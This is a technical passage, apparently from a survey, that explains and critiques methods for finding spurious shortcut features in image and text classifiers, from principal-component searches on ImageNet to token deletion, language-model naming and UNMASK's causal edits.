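Neuhaus and colleagues begin by multiplying each internal feature by its weight for class $k$. This gives every image $x$ a list of contributions, $\psi_k(x)$, with one number per neuron. They then apply principal component analysis to the lists of all the training images of the class. It finds the direction $v_1$ along which the lists vary most, then the perpendicular direction $v_2$ along which they vary most after that, and so on. The contribution of component $l$ to the class score is

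$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\,\big\langle \psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k,\; v_l \big\rangle$$

where $\bar\psi_k$ is the average list for the class and the angle brackets stand for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The contributions add up to the score:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l(x) + \text{constant}$$

The constant is the average score of the class's training images, which is 6 in the three-image example. The bird and the feeder vary independently in that example, so they are the two components. The bird component is 4, 0 and −4 for the three images, and the feeder component is −1, 2 and −1. The hummingbird at the feeder therefore scores 6 + 0 + 2 = 8.

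Components are more useful than neurons when several neurons respond to the same thing. Suppose four neurons share the bird's contribution equally, each contributing 1.25 on average, while a fifth neuron contributes 1 on average for the feeder. Someone who inspects only the top four neurons sees the same close-up at the top of all four lists and misses the feeder. Principal component analysis merges the four bird neurons into one component because they rise and fall together, and the feeder becomes the second component.

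Ranking by variation also favours different features from ranking by average. A feature that adds 2 points to 10% of the images has the same average contribution, 0.2, as one that adds 0.2 points to every image, but the first has a variance of 0.36 and the second has none. Components therefore capture features that set some images apart from the rest of the class. A shortcut equally strong in every training image ends up in the constant and appears in no component, although ranking neurons by average contribution could still find it.

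The search itself has four steps:

1. Keep the 128 components along which the class varies most.
2. For each one, start with a plain grey image and change its pixels in 200 small steps to increase $\alpha_l$, within a limit on the total change.
3. Keep the ten components whose synthesised images the model assigns to the class with the highest confidence.
4. Show a person each synthesised image, the five training images with the highest $\alpha_l$, and Grad-CAM heatmaps for the component.

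The person marks a component as a shortcut if the synthesised image mainly shows something other than the object, the training images consistently show that same thing, and the heatmaps mostly miss the object.

Singla and Feizi made their amplified copies from photographs that usually contained the object already. This method starts from a grey image, so if the result looks like a feeder without a bird and the model still classifies it as "hummingbird", the feeder can probably trigger the class. The third step also discards components that only add to the score.

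A machine-learning researcher spent about 45 seconds on each class, or about 13 hours on all of ImageNet, and marked 337 components as shortcuts. A second person checked them, and the researchers dropped any on which the two disagreed. This left 322 shortcuts in 233 classes.

### Comparing the two searches

The neuron search reported almost twice as many shortcuts, 630 compared with 322, but its criteria were looser. It counted any feature that at least three of five workers placed outside the object, whether or not the feature could trigger the class. The two searches also used different robust networks and covered different numbers of features per class, five neurons compared with ten components.

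Despite its higher total, the neuron search missed the hummingbird feeder, which is clearly visible in 15% of the training images of hummingbirds. The top five neurons for the class mostly showed similar images, as in the example with four bird neurons. For 46 of 100 classes in which Neuhaus and colleagues had confirmed a harmful shortcut, the neuron search had reported none. These include "koala", where the shortcut is the plants around the animal, and "freight car", where it is graffiti.

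That count favours the components, because it covers 100 classes in which the component search had succeeded. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore also compared the methods on all 1,000 classes, using the same robust network as Singla and Feizi. For each class, they took the top five neurons and the top five components, and represented each by the five images that activated it most. They then measured how different each image was from the closest image for each of the other four neurons or components. The components' images were more varied by three measures of visual similarity.

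The researchers acknowledge that the similarity measures may not mean much for very different images, but counting identical images avoids this problem. Identical images were much more common among the neurons than among the components. The worst class for neurons had 28 pairs of identical images, compared with 10 in the worst class for components. For "badger", three of the five neurons had the same five top images. For "groom", four neurons showed nearly the same pictures, while three of the components showed shortcuts: the bride, the ceiling and its lights, and trees and bushes.

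More varied images don't always reveal more shortcuts. Components did worst on variety for "lumbermill", where two pairs of them showed much the same tree trunks and planks, but the trunks are a shortcut that the neurons missed. For "English foxhound", the neurons' images were all different, yet only the components revealed a white fence. Neuhaus and colleagues say that components generally find more shortcuts even under the looser criteria, but their comparison of all 1,000 classes measures variety, not the number of shortcuts.

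None of these researchers compared their search with inspecting the images that have the highest class score. The three-image example shows that the two methods can give different results, but not how often they do on real data. One direct test would be to count how many of the 322 confirmed shortcuts are visible in the 20 highest-scoring images of their class.

### Photographs that show only the shortcut

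The feeder was synthesised, so Neuhaus and colleagues also looked for real photographs that contain the shortcut without the object. They sorted the nine million photographs in OpenImages, a public collection, by $\alpha_l$ and inspected the top-ranked ones. The resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 shortcuts. Two people had to agree that each photograph showed the shortcut but not the object, and at least two of four classifiers had to assign it to the shortcut's class.

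The researchers score a model by how well its confidence in the class separates these photographs from ordinary test images of the class. The score is the AUC, which here is the probability that a random image with the object gets a higher confidence than a random image with only the shortcut. A model that didn't rely on the shortcut should score 1. The table gives the average over the 100 classes. SpuFix is a correction that subtracts the positive contributions of the known shortcut components from the class score. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes.

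| Model | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC | Mean AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 82.8% | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
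| BEiT-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 88.6% | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| EVA-Giant | Several large collections, then ImageNet | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

More accurate models usually do better, but ResNet-101 does much worse than the slightly less accurate ResNet-50. Training on ImageNet-21k helps, probably because some of the shortcuts, such as flags and bird feeders, are separate classes in that dataset, so training pushes the model to distinguish a flag from a flagpole. Models trained on ImageNet-21k still do poorly on "flagpole".

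The robust ResNet-50 is at a disadvantage because its own components selected the photographs. This probably doesn't fully explain its low score, since the other robust network, which Singla and Feizi used, scored only 0.651.

A model can have a high AUC and still mislabel most images that show only the shortcut. If a model gives every hummingbird a confidence of 95% and every empty feeder a confidence of 80%, its AUC is a perfect 1, but it labels every feeder "hummingbird". The shortcut for "quill" is handwriting. A ConvNeXt-L trained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet has an AUC of 0.93 for this class, but it labels more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting "quill". It also labels every photograph in the "puck" set "puck". The puck in the training images is often too small to see, and Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the model never learned what one looks like and recognises ice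 hockey instead.

The photographs also don't measure how often a shortcut misleads a model in general, because the researchers kept only those that had misled at least two classifiers. They therefore collected 30 others without consulting any model: ten of feeders, ten of the houses and canals that accompany gondolas, and ten of US flags. The robust ResNet-50 assigned 21 of the 30 to the shortcut's class, and SpuFix reduced this to 7. Though small, this check supports the conclusions that the shortcuts trigger their classes even in photographs nobody selected for that purpose, and that the components account for much of the effect.

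Later work has reused both the photographs and the list of classes. For each of seven ImageNet classes, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced which internal features a vision transformer used on a single image containing a known shortcut, and found the shortcut feature each time. Switching off that feature reduced the model's reliance on the shortcut almost as much as SpuFix did. The shortcuts were known in advance, so this tests whether someone can locate a known shortcut in a model, not whether they would discover it.

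*SpurLens* applies its search for named cues to the same 100 classes, but with models that answer questions about pictures. GPT-4, a language model, generated 32 possible cues for each class. For the fish "tench", the largest gap in accuracy between pictures with and without a cue was 22 percentage points for Llama 3.2 and 5.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, and the cue was reeds in both cases. Chance probably inflates both figures, because each is the largest of many gaps, and each gap was measured on 50 pictures with the cue and 50 without.

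### Sorting a class by its shortcuts

After people have labelled the neurons, an auditor can use the shortcut neurons to sort the whole class. Wang and colleagues do this in *Spuriosity Rankings*, with the 630 shortcuts from the neuron search. They define the spuriosity of an image $x$ as

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{r_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $S$ is the set of shortcut neurons for the class, $r_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its average and standard deviation over the class. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation puts all the neurons on one scale, so a neuron with large activations doesn't dominate.

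When a class has several shortcuts, averaging their scores can hide one of them. An image that is 3 standard deviations above average on one shortcut and 1 below on another gets a spuriosity of 1. An image that is 1.5 above on both gets 1.5 and ranks higher, although it is a weaker example of the first shortcut. An auditor who wants to recognise a particular shortcut should look at each neuron's list first. The combined ranking is more useful for measuring how much a model's accuracy depends on shortcuts overall.

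The ranking also gives some evidence that shortcuts found in one model exist in others. Wang and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell in each class when the shortcuts were weak. These drops had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models, and they varied about three times as much between classes as between models. Both results suggest that shortcuts come mainly from the training data, which models of different designs share.

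Two ways of measuring reliance on these shortcuts give conflicting results for CLIP, the model that matches pictures to text. Wang and colleagues found that CLIP did better on images with weak shortcuts than other models' results would predict. Singla and colleagues, who added noise to everything outside the core features, found CLIP highly susceptible to shortcuts. The first test has the advantage of using only real photographs, but photographs with and without a shortcut may differ in other ways too. Noise can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, so neither result is conclusive.

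Wang and colleagues also used the ranking to correct five models, retraining the last layer of each on the 100 images with the weakest shortcuts in each of the 357 classes. The gap in accuracy between images with strong and weak shortcuts fell below 5 percentage points, while overall accuracy dropped by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random images per class didn't close the gap.

### Depending on a robust model

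Both searches need a robust model to produce recognisable pictures of its features, but the robust ResNet-50 classifies only 57.4% of ImageNet's test images correctly, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The robust model may also have learned different shortcuts from the model an auditor wants to check.

Most of the evidence suggests that the shortcuts carry over to other models. The same photographs misled ordinary models, and classes that depend on shortcuts in one model tend to do so in others. But this evidence covers only shortcuts that the robust model had learned. If an ordinary model relied on a fine texture that robust training suppresses, neither search would reveal it. SpuFix also improved ordinary models much less than the robust one, partly because they had less to gain, and perhaps also because components can't be matched perfectly between models.

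Robust training needs a lot of computation and data, which makes these searches hard to use on small datasets. Wang and colleagues propose keeping the internal features of a robust ImageNet model and training only the final weighted sum on the new task, which takes minutes. On Waterbirds, this revealed neurons that respond to the background. On UTKFace, a collection of portraits, it revealed that a suit and tie counted towards "male" and the colour pink towards "female".

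This shortcut-finding model has to represent the new images with features learned from ImageNet. It may have no neuron that responds to a hospital's metal token on an X-ray, because such tokens, unlike backgrounds and clothing, are not common in ImageNet.

### Neurons that respond to two things

Looking at one neuron at a time works best if each neuron responds to one thing. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, tested this on ordinary networks with the coloured patches in skin-lesion images. Their neuron spurious score measures how much of a neuron's heatmap falls on the shortcut:

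$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\text{bright area of neuron } i \text{ that lies on the shortcut in image } j}{\text{total bright area of neuron } i \text{ in image } j}$$

Each neuron's score was averaged over 50 training images, using heatmaps drawn with Grad-CAM. In a ResNet-18, the scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Heatmaps for neurons scoring above 0.7 consistently highlighted the patch, and those for neurons scoring below 0.2 consistently highlighted the lesion. For neurons in between, the heatmaps highlighted the patch in some images and the lesion in others, so an auditor's verdict would depend on which five images ranked highest.

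Switching off the neurons with scores above 0.7 raised accuracy on malignant images with a pasted patch only from 37% to 40%, so most of the patch's effect must pass through other neurons. In another experiment, Le and colleagues removed connections throughout the network that were needed only for benign images with patches. Accuracy on malignant images *without* patches then fell from 57% to 49%, apparently because the removed connections had also helped the network to recognise cancer.

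In a vision transformer, the average score was 0.23, compared with 0.40 for the ResNet-18, and there were no clear shortcut neurons. Yet the transformer relied on the patches even more: its accuracy on malignant images with a pasted patch was 16%. A search of its neurons could therefore miss a serious shortcut. Part of the difference in scores may come from the heatmaps, which spread over more of the picture in the transformer.

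The neuron spurious score requires an outline of the shortcut in every image, so it can be used to check a suspected shortcut but not to find a new one. Le and colleagues also tested only ordinary networks. The neurons of a robust network may be easier to separate, but they are also shared between classes. Wang and colleagues found that 63.8% of their shortcut features were core features of some other class. For example, one neuron that responds to flowers is a core feature of "daisy" and a shortcut for "monarch butterfly".

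### Splitting one heatmap into parts

Combinations of neurons can separate features that single neurons mix. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues look for such combinations in an inner layer of an ordinary network. They divide the layer's activations into a few sets of perpendicular directions, called subspaces, and draw a heatmap for each. These add up to the ordinary heatmap. For the class "basketball", the heatmaps of four subspaces highlighted the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

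A division by variation alone could pick out something that varies a lot but that the model ignores. Chormai and colleagues therefore use both the activations, $a$, and a list $c$ of how strongly the score responds to each activation. The relevance of subspace $k$, whose directions are the columns of the matrix $U_k$, is

$$R_k = (U_k^{\top} a)^{\top}(U_k^{\top} c)$$

A subspace's relevance is large only if the image produces activity in the subspace and that activity affects the score. The method adjusts the subspaces until each has high relevance on some of the images. Neuhaus and colleagues take the model into account more simply, by multiplying each feature by its weight before looking for components. This works only in the last layer, where the score is a weighted sum of the features.

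Chormai and colleagues tested their method on the watermarks in ImageNet's "carton" class. One of four subspaces highlighted the watermark, and its relevance separated images with a watermark from those without one with an AUC of 0.909. When they clustered whole heatmaps into four groups, as SpRAy does, the best group had an AUC of 0.842. The comparison covers only one class and one artefact, which earlier work had identified. They also set the number of groups to match the number of subspaces, so SpRAy might have done better with more groups.

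The researchers then added watermarks to a quarter of the test images of four classes that the model tends to confuse with cartons. Accuracy on the five classes fell from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the watermark subspace's unusually high contributions from the "carton" score recovered 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer on watermarked images recovered 4.8, but requires making such images.

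This method appeals to auditors mainly because it doesn't need a robust model. But it doesn't synthesise an image that would show whether the shortcut alone can trigger the class, so auditors need an intervention test to find out.

### Disagreements and shortcuts without a shape

Each of these searches produces a list of features, and someone then has to decide which are shortcuts. Singla and Feizi found that workers' answers depended on how the question was worded. In an early trial, they described a shortcut as something that could be removed without changing what the object is. Workers called a dog's legs a shortcut, because a dog without visible legs is still a dog. Singla and Feizi then redefined a shortcut as a feature that is not part of the object.

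Votes can be unstable. The workers called three of the four similar neurons for "groom" shortcuts and one a core feature, and three of the four decisions were by three votes to two. Neuhaus and colleagues avoided such results by requiring two people to agree, which makes the list more reliable but may leave out real shortcuts on which the two disagreed.

Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss shortcuts such as gender or race, which a heatmap or an amplified image can't show. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the lists of images can sometimes reveal such shortcuts. They examined a hair colour classifier trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Gender was already a known shortcut. For some neurons, the heatmaps highlighted the face instead of the hair, which could have had many explanations. But the people in the top images all appeared to be of one race and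 those in the bottom images of another. The researchers concluded that the model may associate brown skin with brown hair and fail on blond people with brown skin.

The heatmap showed the location, and comparing the two ends of the list suggested what mattered there. Lighting or portrait style could also explain the difference, and testing the model on people with each combination of skin and hair colour would settle which explanation is right.

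## Discovery with little or no inspection by people

The searches by neuron and by principal component both end with people inspecting images. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 automate part of this work. Some calculate how much a model depends on what is outside the object, and others use a language model to name what a group of images has in common. The most thorough check, from a method for text, removes each suspected cue and measures how the prediction changes.

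### Deleting one square of the image at a time

A vision transformer turns each square of a picture into a list of numbers called a token. ViT-B/16, a common design, makes 196 tokens from a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. It can run on any number of tokens, so a researcher can delete one square and run the model on the other 195. A convolutional network needs something to fill the gap, and the filling can change the network's prediction. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) masked parts of some pictures, and a ResNet-50 labelled a corgi "doormat" and a small bird "crossword puzzle". Vision transformers still classified the same pictures correctly with the masked tokens deleted.

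Their method, whose journal version Kang and colleagues published in April 2026, needs an image, its label and a box that someone has drawn around the object. It records the model's confidence in the correct class, deletes each token in turn, and records how far the confidence falls. That fall is the token's influence, $z_i$. The method then compares the influence of tokens outside the box with that of tokens inside it, in two ways:

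$$\text{M-TSI} = \frac{\text{largest } z_i \text{ outside}}{\text{largest } z_i \text{ inside}} \qquad\qquad \text{A-TSI} = \frac{\text{average } z_i \text{ outside}}{\text{average } z_i \text{ inside}}$$

A token spuriosity index (TSI) above 1 means that the area outside the box matters more than the area inside it. Suppose a box covers 40 tokens, with an average influence of 0.01 and a largest influence of 0.04. Outside the box, a watermark fills one token with an influence of 0.10, and the other 155 tokens have none. M-TSI is 2.5, but A-TSI is only 0.06 because averaging dilutes the influence of a small artefact. Both can miss an artefact that covers several tokens, because deleting one token changes little if the model can recognise the artefact from any one of them.

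Kang and colleagues tested three ViT-B/16 models on ImageNet's validation images, leaving out 11,221 whose boxes cover nearly the whole image. One model learned from labels in the ordinary way, while the other two, DINO and MAE, first learned from images without labels. On the 26,317 images that all three models classified correctly, the average M-TSI was 0.64 for the ordinary model, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. Models with the same design can therefore rely on the surroundings to very different degrees, depending on how they were trained.

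"Space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the three highest averages for every model, between 2.6 and 5.0. This fits the earlier searches, which found shortcuts for "space bar" and "puck". But these objects are tiny, and M-TSI tends to be higher for small objects even without a shortcut. If a box covers 10 of the 196 tokens and the influences are random, the largest influence falls outside the box 95% of the time. Kang and colleagues think M-TSI detects shortcuts better when the object is small, but part of the increase may occur simply because a small box covers few tokens.

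They then looked through several hundred images with high scores to find the cause. Some showed watermarks, or people who usually accompany the object, such as players in sports pictures. Others had inconsistent boxes, as in the class "rapeseed", where one box surrounded a few plants and another a whole field. Someone has to look at the pictures to tell a faulty box from a shortcut.

The researchers acknowledge that they haven't validated the index against known shortcuts. They compared it with a test that adds noise inside and outside the core features, using 4,375 images from 20 classes. In 60% to 80% of the images, depending on the model and the index, the two methods agreed on whether the area outside the core features mattered more. Chance could explain much of this agreement, since two unrelated methods that each put 80% of images below 1 would agree on 68%.

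Scores based on Grad-CAM heatmaps were almost unrelated to those based on token influence, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.33. Deleting the 20 tokens that Grad-CAM ranked highest lowered the ordinary model's confidence by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.20 for the 20 most influential tokens. This comparison favors token influence, which is itself a measure of lost confidence.

In a medical case study, Kang and colleagues trained the three models to classify invasive breast masses on mammograms and used the breast area as the box. In some high-scoring images, the influential tokens lay on chest fat outside the breast. The researchers show selected images and don't count how many are affected, so the case study suggests a shortcut but doesn't show how common it is or whether it leads to wrong diagnoses.

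### Patches that a language model names

Token influence shows where a model responds but doesn't name what is there. Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, add a description in words. Their method needs a trained vision transformer and a held-out set of images with class labels, but no boxes. It has five steps:

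1. Average the tokens of each image in the last layer, and divide the images into two clusters.
2. Keep the 20 images closest to the centre of each cluster.
3. Among their patches (the squares behind the tokens), find the 200 per cluster that differ most from the patches of the other cluster.
4. Have LLaVA, a model that describes pictures, caption these patches, and have a language model reduce the captions to one sentence about a possible shortcut.
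5. Decide which cluster contains the shortcut, either by reading the sentences or by an automatic rule.

The automatic rule looks for a cluster in which most images belong to one class and the model is confident about all of them. In such a cluster, the model classifies images from the main class correctly and the rest incorrectly. To correct the model, the method deletes every patch that resembles the shortcut patches and retrains the last layer.

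*Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* tests this on skin lesions with coloured patches, knee X-rays with added letter markers, and watermarked cartons paired with a class of storage chests. Its supplement gives the clustering accuracy. The last two columns show accuracy on images where the shortcut points to the wrong class, such as malignant lesions with a patch.

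| Images | Clustering accuracy | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 76.0% | 51.7% | 74.7% |
| Knee X-rays | 100% | 37.3% | 81.7% |
| Cartons and chests | 91.6% | 69.0% | 87.0% |

The 76% for skin lesions is probably little better than no clustering. About a quarter of the images in that dataset have a patch, so calling every image unpatched would be right about 75% of the time. For the cartons, if most of the chosen images had a watermark, the clusters may have separated the two classes rather than images with and without watermarks.

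The later steps seem to compensate for poor clusters because they use only the most typical images. The researchers inspected 200 image patches from the skin-lesion shortcut cluster, and all of them showed the coloured patch. The correction deleted something from 89.6% of the lesion images with a coloured patch and 5.0% of those without one.

The descriptions were usually good enough for a person to recognise the shortcut. For the skin lesions, one language model's description was "blue and yellow circles on white backgrounds". Fifty participants, who saw no pictures, read three such descriptions per dataset and chose the one most likely to describe a shortcut. They were right 91.2% of the time, compared with 51.3% by chance. But the researchers had already chosen the right cluster and checked that the correct answer was among the options, so the study measures only how well people recognise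 a shortcut that has already been found.

The language models also proposed shortcuts for the harmless clusters. One gave "the presence of skin in the image" as a possible shortcut for the lesion classifier, and another gave a repeated pattern of bones for the knee X-rays. Because the models were prompted to name a shortcut, their answers are no evidence that one exists. The automatic rule has the same weakness, because it always picks the cluster with the higher score, even if neither contains a shortcut.

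Using two clusters also makes it hard to capture several shortcuts. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the researchers expected to find gender but found clothing colour, jewellery and neckties. When they removed one shortcut, the model used another.

### Searching neurons by text

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for searching all of a model's neurons with words. For each neuron, the method collects the images that activate it most, crops them to the relevant part, and passes the crops to CLIP, which matches images to text. CLIP turns each crop into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists represents the neuron. Thirty images per neuron were enough for a stable average on ImageNet.

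CLIP turns a phrase such as "watermark" into a list of the same kind, so a program can rank neurons by their similarity to the phrase. The method first subtracts each neuron's similarity to an empty phrase, which lowers the rank of neurons that are close to any text. If one neuron has a similarity of 0.30 to "watermark" and 0.24 to the empty phrase, and another has 0.27 and 0.15, the second ranks higher (0.12 compared with 0.06).

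A text search finds only the concepts a user thinks to search for. For an audit, the user therefore supplies a list of valid concepts and a list of shortcuts, and the method measures how closely each neuron matches each list. A neuron that matches neither is "unexpected" and worth inspecting. Dreyer and colleagues apply this to melanoma classifiers, taking the valid concepts from the ABCDE rule, a checklist of warning signs. A separate attribution method estimates how much each neuron contributes to a prediction.

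The average can hide the fact that a neuron responds to two things, as some neurons did in Le and colleagues' skin-lesion classifier. If half of a neuron's top images show coloured patches and half show lesions, their average lies between the two and may match the valid list well enough for the neuron to pass.

A search can also start from examples. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, begin with a few images known to contain an artefact and find a direction in the model's internal features that separates them from other images. They rank the whole dataset by this score:

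$$s(x) = h^{\top} a(x)$$

Here $a(x)$ lists the internal features of image $x$, and $h$ is the direction. A person checks the top images and corrects the labels, and the program calculates a better direction from the corrected labels. This greatly reduces the labelling, but someone still has to find the first examples. Programs can find directions without any examples, but Pahde and colleagues point out that a person then has to work out which direction, if any, represents the artefact.

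### Concepts a class depends on but seldom appears with

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to identify the shortcuts statistically. They train a second network to reproduce part of the calculation in each layer of a vision transformer. The second network has 6,144 features, which they call concepts, and uses only a few at a time. Its weights show how strongly one concept feeds into another, and the resulting map of connections is a concept circuit.

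To find shortcuts, the method starts from the concept that most affects a class and looks at the concepts feeding into it. It also counts how often each of these is active together with the class concept, on pictures of the class from three datasets. The method treats a strongly connected concept as a real cause if it is often active alongside the class concept, and flags it as a shortcut if it seldom is.

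Chen and colleagues show results for two classes. The method flagged graffiti for "freight car" and the bird feeder for "hummingbird", both of which Neuhaus and colleagues had found with principal components. These results show that the method can find known shortcuts, but not how many false alarms it would produce across all 1,000 classes.

The rule also assumes that shortcuts are rare in pictures of the class, but many are common. Coloured patches are common among the ISIC Archive's benign images, so the method could count them as a cause of the class. It could also flag a rare core feature, such as a bird's spread wings, as a shortcut. Combining datasets helps with hummingbirds, which many collections contain, but a hospital may have only one source of scans.

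The strength of a connection is hard to measure for rare concepts. Chen and colleagues found that the raw weight can be large between concepts that have nothing to do with each other and are rarely active together. They therefore multiply it by how often both are active:

$$\hat{w}_{s \to t} = P(s \text{ and } t \text{ both active}) \times w_{s \to t}$$

This removes many false connections but also lowers the weight of every rare concept, the kind the search is meant to find.

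The adjusted weights identify concepts that affect the model's answers. For 50 random classes, the researchers replaced the values of the ten highest-weighted concepts with their averages. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, and an ordinary vision transformer's fell from 70% to 44%. Replacing random concepts had little effect. The experiment didn't test whether the flagged concepts are shortcuts.

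In another experiment, on Waterbirds, they switched off the concepts that were active in the circuit for only one kind of background. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%. But they had to know that the background was the shortcut, so this tests correction rather than discovery. People still have to interpret each concept by looking at the pictures that activate it most.

### A search that ends in a causal check

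*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) works on text, where a program can check exactly whether a cue is present. Ravuru and Srivastava tested it mainly on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. A classifier has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are a known shortcut to the answer "contradiction", because the people who wrote the contradictions often used them.

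First, the language model GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. On MNLI it proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after the program removed faulty code and duplicates. The program then kept the ten best patterns that were statistically linked to a label both in one part of the data and in a part held back for checking.

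A cue can be linked to a label in the data without the classifier using it, so the next step is to look at examples where the cue and the label disagree. The table shows invented results for 5,000 sentence pairs.

| Negation in the second sentence | True label | Pairs | Classifier answers "contradiction" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Contradiction | 600 | 540 (90%) |
| No | Contradiction | 1,000 | 800 (80%) |
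| Yes | Something else | 400 | 60 (15%) |
| No | Something else | 3,000 | 120 (4%) |

The top two rows don't help much, because the classifier may answer "contradiction" for the right reason. In the bottom two, "contradiction" is always wrong, and the classifier makes this mistake 15% of the time with a negation word and 4% of the time without one. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{r_1 - r_0}{\sqrt{r(1-r)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}\right)}} = \frac{0.15 - 0.04}{0.012} \approx 9.2$$

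where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the two error rates, $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of pairs, and $r$ is the error rate for both rows together. The cue passes if $z$ is above about 2.3, which chance alone would produce 1% of the time.

Passing the screening doesn't prove that the negation word causes the mistakes, since sentences with negation may just be harder. All ten patterns on MNLI passed for both classifiers tested, BERT and RoBERTa, so any filtering was left to the last step.

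In the last step, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the cue is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. The program then compares the classifier's output on the original and rewritten texts. A cue counts as used if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. A person audited 100 rewritten texts, and 94 had kept the correct label.

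By this test, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Removing negation words lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 points. The pattern that failed the test for both classifiers combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, and it had the strongest link to its label of all ten. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong link in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it, but the test of this pattern may have been too small to detect a real effect. It had only 27 original examples, compared with 421 for negation words, and removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points, nearly as much as removing negation words.

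On film reviews, the test rejected as shortcuts all 13 patterns it could check across two datasets. These were words such as "excellent", which help make a review positive. When the rewrite replaces "excellent" with other praise, the review is still positive and the classifier's output hardly changes. An edit that preserves meaning can therefore distinguish a core feature from a shortcut without a person having to judge it.

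The separation is less clear for toxic comments. The method found the names of religious, racial and other groups, which are real shortcuts. It also counted insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" as a shortcut, though they are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, and they had the largest effect of all. The rewrites often removed several cues at once, so the measured effect of each cue is an upper limit.

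### Comparing the methods

The table compares the five methods that search for shortcuts. The rows use different datasets and measures, so they don't show which methods work better.

| Method | Can it find a cue nobody thought of? | What people must supply | Causal check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token removal (Kang and colleagues) | Yes, if it lies outside the box | Boxes and class labels | Partial, by deleting one token at a time | 197 runs of the model per image |
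| Named patches (Kuhn and colleagues) | Yes, if it dominates one of the two clusters | Class labels | Partial, by deleting all similar patches | About two minutes on a laptop |
| SemanticLens (Dreyer and colleagues) | Only as an "unexpected" neuron | Lists of valid and spurious concepts | None in the search itself, which relies on similarity and attribution | About 30 images per neuron, passed through CLIP |
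| Concept circuits (Chen and colleagues) | Yes, if it is rare in the class | Images sorted by class | Tests the strongest concepts, not the flagged ones | Training a second network for each model |
| *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava) | Yes, if GPT-4o proposes it and code can express it | Class labels | Yes, by editing out each cue | $9.54 in fees for a full run |

The partial checks only remove a cue. Kuhn and colleagues also measured accuracy on images with an inserted shortcut, but an auditor has to find the shortcut before making such images.

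A fair comparison would run several methods on the same shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava come closest to this. They tested four ways of finding cues in toxic comments by correcting the same classifier with the cues from each, then measuring its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately. That accuracy was 59.0% without correction, 64.8% with the ten single words most strongly linked to a label, 65.1% with unchecked suggestions from a language model, 68.2% with single words plus a statistical check, and 71.8% with *UNMASK*.

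The order changed with a different correction method, which gave 69.3% for the single words and 66.0% for *UNMASK*. Accuracy after correction therefore depends on the correction method as well as the discovery method. Counting how many of eight known identity groups each list of cues mentioned is a more direct comparison of discovery. *UNMASK* found six and missed "male" and "female". The ten single words were all insults, so they included none of the groups. A similar test for images could plant several artefacts and count how many each method names, along with its false alarms on models trained with the same artefacts spread evenly over the classes.

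### When the naming model has the same blind spot

Using a model to name the cues works only if that model can detect a cue and identify it as unrelated to the task. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder, and SemanticLens uses CLIP directly. If the audited classifier depends on something that CLIP barely encodes, both methods may miss it.

An audit could miss a shortcut and still appear successful. Suppose a neuron responds to a slight colour shift from one hospital's scanner. The images that activate it most are all ordinary X-rays from that hospital, and CLIP may place them close to the phrase "chest X-ray". If so, the neuron matches the list of valid concepts and the audit approves it. Pahde and colleagues give colour and brightness shifts between scanners as examples of artefacts without a location, so a crop or a patch wouldn't isolate them either.

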